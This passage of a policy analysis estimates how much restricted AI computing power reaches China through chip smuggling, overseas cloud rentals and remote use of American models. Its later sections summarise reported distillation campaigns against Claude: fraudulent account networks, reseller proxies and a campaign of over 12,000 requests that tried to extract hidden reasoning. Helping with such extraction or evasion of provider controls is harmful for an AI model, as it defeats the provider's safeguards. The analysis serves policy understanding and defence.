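The 240,000 figure seems to include chips that never went to China. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion* breaks the sum down into $4.6 billion through Megaspeed, $2 billion through its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix, and the rest from other sources. The $4.6 billion matches the value of the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed had imported by November 2025. If the 240,000 excluded those chips, the other $2.9 billion would have paid for all 240,000 at about $12,000 each, far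 too little for H100s. If it included them, the $2.9 billion would have paid for 104,000 chips at about $28,000 each, a normal price.

But Megaspeed installed many of its chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese customers, as The Standard also mentions. Nvidia's inspectors had counted 86,000 there. Nvidia later visited more Megaspeed warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all the chips, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*. Nvidia has not said how many chips were in those warehouses. It told US officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Grunewald, who also co-wrote the CNAS estimate, considers it unclear how far the 240,000 chips overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

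The chip types also don't match. Epoch AI assumed that 80% of Megaspeed's missing chips were Blackwells, but The Information's list contains no Blackwells. Either that assumption is wrong, or most of the 50,000 missing chips are not among the 240,000.

The next table shows the diversion model with the Megaspeed entry replaced or added to under different assumptions. It counts each of the 240,000 chips as one H100e, which slightly overstates their total because some were A100s. The last column gives the detection rate that would keep the model's total at 625,000, the result of the hand calculation.

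| Assumption | Alice Huang's network and Megaspeed (H100e) | All cases | Total at a detection rate of 24.5% | Detection rate that leaves the total unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the allegation | 55,500 | 191,000 | 625,000 | 24.5% |
| None of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips went to China, but the other 104,000 did | 104,000 | 240,000 | 780,000 | 31% |
| The 86,000 chips that Nvidia counted stayed, and the rest went | 154,000 | 290,000 | 950,000 | 37% |
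| All 240,000 went, including Megaspeed's missing chips | 240,000 | 376,000 | 1.23 million | 48% |
| All 240,000 went, on top of Megaspeed's missing chips | 295,500 | 431,000 | 1.41 million | 55% |

The second and third rows fit the prices best. If the detection rate stays the same, they raise the diversion side by a quarter to a half. The blended total would rise only about half as much, to roughly 750,000 to 840,000 H100e, because the resale side would not change.

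Even that is probably too much, because a newly exposed network is also evidence about the detection rate. The model had already counted some of the network's chips as undetected, and discovering them doesn't increase the number of chips in China. If the earlier estimate of the total was right, the detection rate should rise to 31% or 37%, well inside Epoch AI's range. The estimated total should rise only to the extent that the network is bigger than the model predicted.

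The allegation could also be wrong. If Nvidia did find all of Megaspeed's chips outside China and The Information's sources exaggerated the rest, the Megaspeed entry falls to zero and the total at 24.5% drops to about 445,000.

The analysis firm SemiAnalysis published a much higher figure in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, it estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China and says the Commerce Department has reached a similar conclusion. SemiAnalysis has not disclosed the number of chips or how it converted them to power. If the figure covers only the chips, at 700 watts per H200 and 1,000 per B200, it equals 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million B200s, which is 2.1 million to 3.8 million H100e. If it covers whole data centres, including the rest of each server and the cooling, the total could be as low as 900,000 H100e. That would be well within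 Epoch AI's interval, although the SemiAnalysis figure also includes most of 2026.

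## Estimating computing power rented in third countries

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025 excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. When a cloud company in Johor rents chips to a customer in Beijing, the exporting and importing countries' customs figures match, inspectors find every server in place, and Nvidia's location software correctly reports that the chips are in Malaysia.

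Large amounts of data can also cross the border unrecorded, as when Chinese engineers carried hard drives to Malaysia in March 2025, according to Fortune. They may have flown to save time, since sending 100 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes more than nine days, while a suitcase of drives arrives overnight. The finished model is far smaller and, at 500 gigabytes, would take little more than an hour to send home.

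Under the usual reading of the rules, most rentals were lawful until November 2026, so they are counted separately from smuggling. Estimating them has to start from contracts, data centers and chip sales instead of border records.

### Rentals on the public record

In December 2025 the Chinese internet company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to a research paper by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank. The paper also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that at least 11 Chinese entities with links to the state have sought restricted technology through cloud services abroad.

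Another large deal was still mostly a plan when it became public. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, describes about 500 systems that ByteDance would use through Aolani Cloud, with hardware costing more than $2.5 billion. Aolani said in March 2026 that it was operating hardware worth about $100 million. At $44,000 to $49,000 per chip in a complete rack, that is 2,000 to 2,300 chips. Counting all 36,000 as rented in March would have overstated the number in operation by a factor of about 16.

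| Case | Capacity | H100e | What nobody has established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent in Japan | 15,000 B200s | 38,000 | Length of the contract |
| ByteDance and Aolani in Malaysia | 36,000 B200s planned | 91,000 | How many chips Aolani installed |
| Megaspeed in Southeast Asia | 86,000 chips counted by Nvidia | Up to 190,000 | Who used them; the mix of chips |
| DayOne Nusajaya, a site in Johor | 473 megawatts of computing equipment | 584,000 | Who owns and uses the chips |

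The Megaspeed row assumes that the installed chips had the same mix Epoch AI assumes for the missing ones, which is four-fifths B200s. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed sold remote access to Chinese firms. No chip should be counted in both the smuggling and rental estimates, so if Megaspeed's audit finds 10,000 of the missing chips running in Malaysia, about 22,000 H100e should be subtracted from the smuggling estimate. They should be added to the rental estimate only if Chinese customers were using them.

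The last row comes from Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*, which estimates the site's capacity from satellite and drone images, cooling equipment and company disclosures. Power alone would give a wide range, because 473 megawatts could run about 370,000 H100e if every chip were an H100 and about 670,000 if every chip were a B200, based on Nvidia's figures for whole servers.

Adding the rows together could count the same server more than once. A rented server has a building owner, a cloud company that owns the chips and a customer who uses them, and a journalist may report it under any of the three names. For example, the public record doesn't rule out that Aolani's chips are in DayOne's building.

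Prices need care too. Tencent's contract works out at $80,000 per chip, about twice what Nvidia charges, because rent also pays for electricity, cooling, staff and profit over several years. If a report gives only the value of a contract, the number of chips is

chips = contract value ÷ (hourly price per chip × hours in the contract)

At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, $1.2 billion would rent about 15,000 chips for three years or 9,000 for five. The Carnegie Endowment says Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's planned capacity for five to seven years, so assuming a shorter contract would often overstate the number of chips.

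### An upper and a lower bound

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China rents between about 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The upper bound is Epoch AI's estimate of the chips sold by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, minus those that nobody could be renting to China.

| Step | H100e left |
|---|---|
| Chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 million |
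| Less sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services | 16 million |
| Less capacity that American frontier AI labs use | 11 million |
| After sorting out Nvidia's remaining customers | 9 million |

King treats the 9 million as capacity that somebody could rent commercially, and says it is far above anything reported. Reaching it would require every other customer in the world to stop renting. Any error in the amounts subtracted also changes the result by the same amount. The frontier labs account for about 5 million, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* warns against assuming that OpenAI and Anthropic rent all of their cloud providers' capacity. If the labs used only 4 million, the upper bound would rise to 10 million.

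The lower bound is the sum of Chinese companies' rentals that journalists have confirmed. King thinks the true number is probably close to it, if the reports are accurate. Unreported deals would raise the total, but some reported deals cover servers that had not yet arrived, as Aolani's did, so actual use on a given day could have been below 670,000.

Neither bound is limited to third countries, because a Chinese company can rent chips in Virginia as well as in Johor. A ceiling for third countries alone can use Epoch AI's finding that about 18% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China:

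20 million × 0.18 = 3.6 million H100e

The 3.6 million figure is approximate, since the 18% runs to the autumn of 2026 and the 20 million stops at the end of 2025. Much of the 3.6 million must also serve European, Japanese and Gulf customers. But it is a tighter limit than 9 million, and we can use it to roughly check the published estimates.

| Estimate of Chinese rentals | H100e | Share of the 9 million for rent | Share of third countries' 3.6 million, if all the rentals were there |
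|---|---|---|---|
| King's lower bound | 670,000 | 7% | 19% |
| ChinaTalk's median | 1,026,000 | 11% | 29% |
| ChinaTalk's upper limit | 1,800,000 | 20% | 50% |

The last figure includes American data centres, and would be hard to believe for third countries alone. ChinaTalk ran a Monte Carlo simulation with a range for each known cluster. The largest uncertainty was over a cluster that Oracle and ByteDance share in Johor. The ranges for American, European and other Asian sites came from tenders and press reports. ChinaTalk then applied a multiplier to allow for undiscovered rentals. If King's 670,000 is a fair total for the reported deals, ChinaTalk's median implies that about a third of the rented capacity had not been reported.

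ChinaTalk calls rentals in third countries the most uncertain part of its count of China's computing power. It asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their capacity served Chinese firms, and none would say. It knows even less about the neoclouds, but reports hearing many stories of Chinese customers pressing them for capacity.

A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much computing power China's AI companies need to train and serve their models. Its total of about 2.8 million H100e nearly matches the supply count. Subtracting the roughly 1.8 million that China owns through lawful purchases, smuggling and its own production leaves about 1 million for rentals. The check is weak, because a demand figure 10% lower would cut the rental estimate by more than a quarter. The two authors say they compared notes only after finishing.

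The percentage that rental adds to China's computing power depends on how much China is estimated to own already. King says that a million rented H100e would raise China's computing power by at least 80%, which implies that China owns no more than 1.25 million. If China owns 1.8 million, as ChinaTalk estimates, the increase is about 55%. It is clearer to publish the rented amount in H100e-years and let readers calculate the percentage.

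Network delay seems unlikely to stop Chinese companies from using distant chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk also raised this doubt. During training, the chips exchange data mainly with each other, inside the building, and a delay of a few hundredths of a second between Beijing and Johor hardly matters to an engineer checking progress. Alibaba and ByteDance have also reportedly trained models in Southeast Asia. A reader's comment on the ChinaTalk article suggested that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle.

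### The data-centre control

On 19 November 2026 the United States began to restrict these rentals directly. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the site gives "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5. That group consists of countries under American arms embargoes. The Vanguard USA counts 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rule applies worldwide, unlike the separate licence requirement for five countries.

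The limit is 12 million TPP, and its equivalent in H100s follows from the chip's peak 8-bit speed:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s, which gives the same answer. About 300 B200s reach the limit, so four full racks of 72 fall just below it and a fifth exceeds it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

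The limit applies to the computing power the listed companies can use, not to the size of the site. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can rent 700 of them to Chinese firms without reaching it. BIS adds together "linked" data centres, which share computing resources and workloads as one system, so two linked halls that each give Chinese customers 500 H100s would count as 1,000. According to Morrison Foerster, an operator that imported its chips for local customers also needs a licence before it switches enough of them to Chinese customers to reach the limit, even if it had no part in the original export.

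Suppliers have to ask who the data centre's customers are and whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. A Singapore-registered subsidiary of a Shanghai company would therefore count as Chinese. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a data centre's inability or refusal to answer as a warning sign that the supplier has to resolve. The control also applies when a customer from an unlisted country uses the chips to train models for a Chinese company.

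Operators already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

BIS exempts computing power that a site supplies only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and posts, provided the supplier files a report. Software that generates new content doesn't qualify. The limit to recommender systems matters for a company like ByteDance, which depends on recommendations but also trains language models. Racks that rank videos during the day and train a chatbot at night would fall outside the exemption, but an inspector would need the operator's job records to detect this.

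BIS bases its claim that some earlier rentals were already illegal on its October 2023 rule, which required a licence for chips supplied "for an entity" headquartered in a listed country. Holland & Knight reports that, in BIS's view, this always included cases where such a company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS has invited companies that broke the requirement to disclose it themselves. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats the claim as a surprise, since the 2023 text didn't mention computing services. WilmerHale points out that BIS had also previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules.

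An estimator can avoid taking sides by sorting rentals according to how much of each site the Chinese customers use.

| Chinese use of a data centre | Before 19 November 2026 | From 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One company uses more than half | Usually treated as lawful; BIS says it needed a licence | Licence, on BIS's reading |
| More than 12 million TPP, but no company uses half | Lawful | Licence, except for recommender systems |
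| Less than 12 million TPP, and no company uses half | Lawful | No licence under the data-centre control |

A Chinese firm that used 12,000 of a site's 20,000 H100s would belong in the first row, and one that used 9,000 in the second.

### What the new records could show

If operators comply, BIS will soon hold information that nobody has had before. Licence applications should name the larger sites with listed customers, and recommender reports should list capacity that serves Chinese companies but needs no licence. Suppliers must also keep records of the checks that data centres make on their customers, as National Law Review explains. BIS doesn't routinely publish any of this, but Congress can, as the House committee did when it released the H200 licence records.

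An application shows the capacity an operator wants permission to supply, which may exceed what customers use. An estimator with the full file could multiply each site's requested capacity by the share of the year that customers rented it, then add up the results in H100e-years. The estimate should list recommender capacity separately, because supplying it breaks no rule.

Operators that ignore the rule won't apply, and comparing two independent lists of sites can suggest how many there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 sites apply for licences and that reporters and satellite analysts independently find 30 sites with large Chinese customers, of which 20 are also on BIS's list. The outside searchers have found half of the applicants. If they are equally good at finding the others, their 30 sites are half of the total:

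40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60 sites

The two lists contain 50 different sites between them, so about ten would be on neither. That estimate is probably too low, because big, well-known data centres are more likely both to apply and to attract reporters, which makes the lists overlap more than they would by chance. Calculating separately for large and small sites reduces the error.

An operator that drops its Chinese customers before the 17 February deadline has no reason to apply, so the applications on file will not include rentals that ended in the grace period. Estimates for 2025 and 2026 will still depend on contracts and press reports.

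Malaysia's planned disclosures of chips and power use would give a ceiling on the computing power each site could rent out, which an estimator could compare with the amount its operator reports to BIS. They would not identify the customers. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists import restrictions and new licence rules among the possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. This gives Malaysia a reason to collect the data, and perhaps also to withhold embarrassing results.

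### Rentals that would still go uncounted

Customers can hide behind intermediaries. A Chinese developer might ask an Indonesian software company to rent the chips in its own name and pass on the login. The rule covers this arrangement, but the data centre's customer check would show an Indonesian firm with Indonesian owners. Payment records and the language of support requests might reveal the real customer, but a supplier in Taiwan would see neither.

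Small rentals don't need a licence. A developer that spread its work over 100 unlinked sites, using 700 H100e at each, would have 70,000 H100e, nearly twice Tencent's deal in Japan. This arrangement would be a poor way to train one very large model, because chips at different sites could not exchange data quickly enough, but it would work well for answering users' questions.

The records don't cover some equipment. A Malaysian data centre that runs only Chinese-made chips buys nothing from the suppliers who report to BIS. Its computing power isn't diverted American technology, so a study of diversion should leave it out, but a study of how much computing power Chinese companies have should include it. The data-centre control applies to sites overseas, so a Chinese company's rental of chips inside the United States would probably not appear in the records either.

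### Whether rental is a leak

People who count rental as a leak argue that the Beijing developer can train the same model on servers in Johor as in Beijing, and keeps it when the lease ends. Rental may also give access to better chips. Nvidia can't sell Blackwell chips to Chinese customers, and licences for the H200 are reportedly capped at 75,000 chips per customer, but King notes that no such cap applied to cloud rentals. ChinaTalk argues that remote access makes the controls on these chips effectively powerless.

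Others see these rentals as ordinary trade. The Carnegie Endowment stressed in May 2026 that the contracts were neither secret nor illegal under the law at the time. The chips also stay where foreign governments can inspect them, and the provider can cut off a customer, which is not possible with a smuggled server. The reported halt in Nvidia's shipments to Southeast Asia disrupted ByteDance's plans with Aolani within days of the new rule. Rental may also replace some smuggling. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* argues that there was little reason to divert chips to China when they could apparently serve Chinese customers lawfully from nearby countries.

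The second view depends on real supervision. A provider can cut off a Chinese customer only if it knows the customer is Chinese, and the American government could hardly supervise rentals without knowing their size. King knew of no provider that shared this figure with the government. The new customer checks could make this view stronger than it was when most of these contracts began, at least for operators that stay in the business and get a licence.

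Congress has not settled the question of BIS's authority either. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over cloud access, but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule. Industry groups and foreign governments have resisted it, according to the Carnegie Endowment. If a court found that BIS lacked the authority, rentals since November 2026 would count as lawful again, even though the same customers were using the chips.

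The net gain from rental is small where a company would otherwise have bought smuggled B200s, so closing the rental market may push some demand back towards smugglers. If rentals fall after February while dealers' prices in China rise, some customers are probably trying to buy the hardware instead.

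## Estimating use of restricted models from places where they are not offered

A Chinese developer who cannot buy or rent enough chips can still query an American model over the internet. Because only text crosses the border, this use leaves no customs records. The provider has the best evidence and chooses what to publish.

### Who sets the limits

Providers mostly decide where to offer their models. OpenAI supports its API (programming interface) only in the countries and territories it lists. Anyone who uses or offers its services in an unsupported country may lose their account, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. Its products are not available in China. In July 2024 the company began blocking API traffic from unsupported places more strictly.

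Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, restricts access by ownership as well as location. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025) says that companies from restricted regions were still using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The new terms bar any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in those regions, as Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported. A Shanghai firm's Singapore subsidiary could therefore have been allowed to use Claude in August 2025 but barred by October, so an estimate needs to record the provider and the date.

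The US government has played a smaller part in restricting access to models. BIS never enforced its control on model weights, and the November 2026 rule removed it from the control list, as Holland & Knight explains.

In June 2026, the government issued an export control directive on foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone instead of sorting customers by nationality. Fable was generally available again by September.

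### Investigations of linked accounts

A provider can see which accounts share a payment method or internet address, or send requests at suspiciously similar times. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of harvesting more than 16 million exchanges (a request and the model's answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

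The developers' purpose was distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to rivals doing it covertly with Claude, in breach of its terms.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, names seven developers and gives totals for five of them.

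| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals add up to about 190 million, but they cover such different periods that the sum does not give a monthly rate. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, yet its daily average is more than three times as high. Extrapolating DeepSeek's two weeks to a year would also be unreliable, since Anthropic may have chosen the busiest two weeks.

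The number of accounts is an even worse measure of use. At its peak, Alibaba's operation sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. Someone who knew only the number of accounts would have thought Moonshot's operation was larger.

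Some of the traffic came from ordinary customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some of their own users' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' output. One of these users worked with data from a Russian defence agency. Estimates of access by place should assign each relayed request to the customer's location, which the provider may not know. Only the exchanges that the developers saved matter for estimating what they could train on.

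Investigators can also attribute traffic to the wrong firm. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in accounts that Alibaba was using, because several organisations bought access from the same proxy services (resellers that pass customers' requests through their own accounts). In February it described one such service that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed harvesting with unrelated requests. Attributing all of a shared network's traffic to one developer would overstate that developer's use, while excluding the network would leave its other customers out of the estimate.

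How much investigators miss is harder to judge. The February account did not mention Alibaba. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* said that Anthropic had not caught China's big technology companies distilling its models, but that they might be doing so too. By September, Alibaba was running the largest operation Anthropic had ever measured. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the jump from 16 million to 190 million came from new harvesting rather than better detection.

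Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. It reports high confidence in its attributions, based partly on request data that matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. Other companies corroborated some of the attributions, but Anthropic hasn't released the underlying records. China's embassy called accusations of this kind against Moonshot entirely unfounded, according to Live Trading News' *United States vs China* (2026).

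### Use per head in a neighbouring country

Most of Moonshot's accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. If many barred users connect through one small country, its recorded use should be higher than its own population would explain. With U as the recorded use, P as the number of people of working age and u as the use per person expected from similar countries,

excess = U − P × u

Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 divides each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use. Singapore scored 4.57, behind Israel at 7.00 and ahead of Australia at 4.10, New Zealand at 4.05 and South Korea at 3.73. Singapore's high score could reflect people in other countries using Claude through it.

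But rich countries use more of everything digital. In the same data, each 1% of extra income per head went with about 0.7% more use per head. Singapore's income per head is roughly $90,000 and Australia's $65,000, so if Singaporeans behaved like Australians with more money, their score would be

4.10 × (90 ÷ 65)^0.7 ≈ 5.1

The same calculation from South Korea, at about $35,000, gives 7.2. Singapore's actual score is below both estimates, so it is not evidence of diversion. However, the two comparison countries are among the most enthusiastic in the data, which makes an excess harder to detect. Singapore might show an excess over less enthusiastic countries with similar incomes, though much of it would probably come from its banks and software firms.

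The index would miss most large-scale harvesting because its country scores cover conversations in the Claude app, and operations like Moonshot's presumably ran through the API. The scores also depend on where a connection appears to come from, so a regional company that sends all its staff's traffic through a Singapore server lawfully inflates Singapore's score.

The resulting bounds are wide, as an invented example shows. A neighbouring country with 4 million people of working age records 30 million exchanges a month, or 7.5 per person. The expected rate, based on similar countries and adjusted for income, is between 5.5 and 6.5 per person, so the excess is between 4 million and 8 million exchanges a month.

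Expected use: 22 million to 26 million

Excess: 4 million to 8 million

If 20% to 70% of the excess comes from restricted users, and travellers, regional offices and local enthusiasm account for the rest, restricted use is between 0.8 million and 5.6 million exchanges, or 3% to 19% of the country's total. The lower bound rises to 1.5 million if investigators have already tied that many of the month's exchanges to restricted users. The lower end is fragile because an expected use of 7.5 exchanges per person would remove the excess altogether.

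Changes in use over time would be more convincing evidence than levels of use. Anthropic barred Chinese-owned subsidiaries in September 2025. If those firms accounted for a large share of Singapore's use, that use should have dipped relative to Australia's. Only Anthropic has daily figures for both countries that include the API, and it could run this test without naming any customer.

### What happens after a block

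Italy provided a cleaner experiment when its data protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 and OpenAI cut off Italian users until late April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used a difference-in-differences design to compare the hourly output of professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. The sample included more than 8,000 users.

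Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the block and then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky also compared Italy's Google searches and use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is, with those of a "synthetic" Italy, a weighted mixture of other countries whose earlier figures had followed Italy's closely. Interest in tools for getting round the block rose significantly higher in the real Italy than in the synthetic one.

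The recovery within days suggests that motivated, technical people quickly regained access. But the study measured code instead of ChatGPT use, and some developers may have gone back to working without it. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by Kreitmeir and Raschky on the same ban, covers more than 36,000 GitHub users. They found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones lost productivity on routine tasks. Coding output is therefore a poor measure of access to ChatGPT. The searches and the Tor traffic are better evidence that people evaded the ban, though they don't show how many succeeded.

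Unlike users in Italy, users in China also face their own government's internet filters and usually need a foreign means of payment to subscribe. The Italian ban lasted about four weeks, too short for a resale trade to develop fully.

A provider with full records could measure rerouting more directly. Suppose it receives 10 million exchanges a day from a country and then blocks that country. If use in neighbouring countries rises over the next month by 3 million exchanges a day more than in comparable countries elsewhere, about 30% of the old use has probably moved to those neighbours. The rest has stopped, switched to another provider's model or moved to countries outside the comparison.

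The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 can't serve as such a test because Anthropic cut off every country at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

Anthropic's defences against harvesting, which it tightened in autumn 2026, provide some indirect evidence. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that the measures have so far reduced the data harvested by distillers by 90% to 99%, and that Anthropic might give up 5% to 7% of its revenue as a result. The lost revenue is an unreliable measure of the value of diverted use, because some of it may come from honest customers who disliked the stricter checks, and users whom Anthropic has failed to identify are still paying. The fall in harvesting may also be overstated, because data taken by a method that Anthropic cannot yet recognise would count as a reduction.

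### Surveys and test purchases

Many people in China who use Claude buy access from resellers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes a large grey market of "transfer stations" that resell access through proxies abroad. Some of these resellers also sell their customers' questions and answers as training data. SenseTime, one of the seven developers Anthropic named, bought transcripts this way. A developer that does this may never use a fraudulent account itself, and the provider will see only the reseller's original customers.

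Ordinary customers' use is substantial compared with the developers' totals. A Chinese app studio used Claude, obtained through resellers, to pose as more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps aimed at Americans. Anthropic counted about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day, which is not far below Zhipu's average. Another reseller's account carried tens of thousands of messages within days for more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom was drafting a grant application on poxviruses.

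A survey in the restricted country could show how common such use is, but people may not admit to breaking a provider's terms. A list experiment is a standard way to estimate use without asking anyone to admit it directly. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and report only how many apply to them. The other half see the same four plus "I used Claude last month". If the first group's average is 2.10 and the second's is 2.28, about 18% used Claude that month.

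This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 people in each group and typical variation in their answers, the 90% interval runs from about 11% to 25%. A direct question would have a margin of about two points either way, but dishonest answers would bias the result.

Neither form of question gets accurate answers from people who don't know which model they are using. Moonshot's customers would have answered "Kimi", the name of its model, even though Claude had written some of the replies they received. Others may pay for Claude and receive a cheaper model, because a reseller can label its service however it likes.

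Test purchases address the second problem. A researcher draws a random sample of sellers, buys access and sends questions whose answers distinguish one model from another. Suppose 50 sellers advertise Claude, the researcher tries 20, and 12 deliver it. The estimate is then 30 genuine sellers out of 50, with a 90% interval of very roughly 22 to 38. Multiplying by the number of customers per seller gives a rough total of customers, though the sample misses sellers who work through private chat groups. Counting sellers also doesn't show who owns them. MiniMax, for example, ran a proxy service through a shell company with no visible link to it.

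With the provider's agreement, the researcher could use the same purchases to estimate the provider's detection rate. The researcher puts a unique phrase in each test message, and the provider looks up which accounts sent them. If the provider had already flagged nine of the 12 resale accounts, its detection rate in the sample would be three-quarters. Without the agreement, the researcher would be breaking the provider's terms and might add to the fraud under study.

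Combining a survey with test purchases would estimate the number of users better than the volume of use. A few businesses like the dating studio can generate more messages than thousands of curious individuals, and a household survey will probably find none of these businesses.

### Why counts don't measure capability

An exchange can be a one-line question or a long programming session. Tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, measure volume more consistently, but they don't show what the buyer learned. Anthropic describes an experiment in which a developer tried more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the successful techniques in a larger operation.

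Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is sceptical, arguing that the benefits vary greatly between abilities and that most distillation uses a model for routine work such as cleaning existing data. A little harvested text can help a developer a lot in an area where it is weak, but much more text may add almost nothing where it is already strong.

DeepSeek trained a small model on only 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, Hindustan Times reports. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are almost 190 times as many, but the gain can't be 190 times as large. The test also measured mathematics, whereas Alibaba mainly sought skill in programming and long, multi-step tasks.

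The gains also spread beyond the developer that collected the data. CNAS (2026) notes that other Chinese developers can train on that developer's model. Ten million exchanges might help the whole industry if the company that collected them publishes its model's weights, but only that company if it is secretive. Adding up each developer's gains would also count some of the same knowledge several times.

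The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that harvesting recovers about half of the lead that American developers' extra computing power should give them over Chinese ones. According to ChinaTalk's summary of its work, leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power, counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Past trends imply that this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. The institute estimated, partly from DeepSeek's distillation experiments, that harvesting recovers about 6.5 of those months.

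Sixteen times the computing power is four doublings, so the institute's figures imply about 3.25 months of lead per doubling. On that basis, 6.5 months is two doublings, and access to American models' answers helps Chinese developers as much as quadrupling their computing power would. If Chinese developers had 50% more computing power than the institute estimates, the ratio would fall from 16 to about 11 and the expected lead to 11 months, leaving a smaller difference for harvesting to explain.

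The institute estimated that China would have access to 4.6 million H100e of computing power by the end of 2026, according to Live Trading News, including about 1 million smuggled and 1 million rented abroad. A mistake in either of those two figures could realistically carry over into the estimate for model access.

The 6.5-month result fits the observed gap. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. But this match doesn't establish the cause, because better algorithms, talented staff or published American research could also have closed part of the distance.

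ChinaTalk replies that the estimate is probably a little low, because Chinese developers also gain from following the leaders in other ways, such as buying training material months later at a fraction of the price. It puts China six to seven months behind and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if China couldn't follow so closely. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap may also be too small, because American companies often keep their best models private for months, and ChinaTalk would add about two months for this. Hindustan Times reports that Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington likewise estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation.

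These estimates rest on similar reasoning, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The new defences may provide a better test. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI reports that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But API customers can still see a model's code and the actions it takes while working, and Chinese developers can train on both. The defences may therefore have less effect in programming, where harvesting seems to have been heaviest, than in mathematics.

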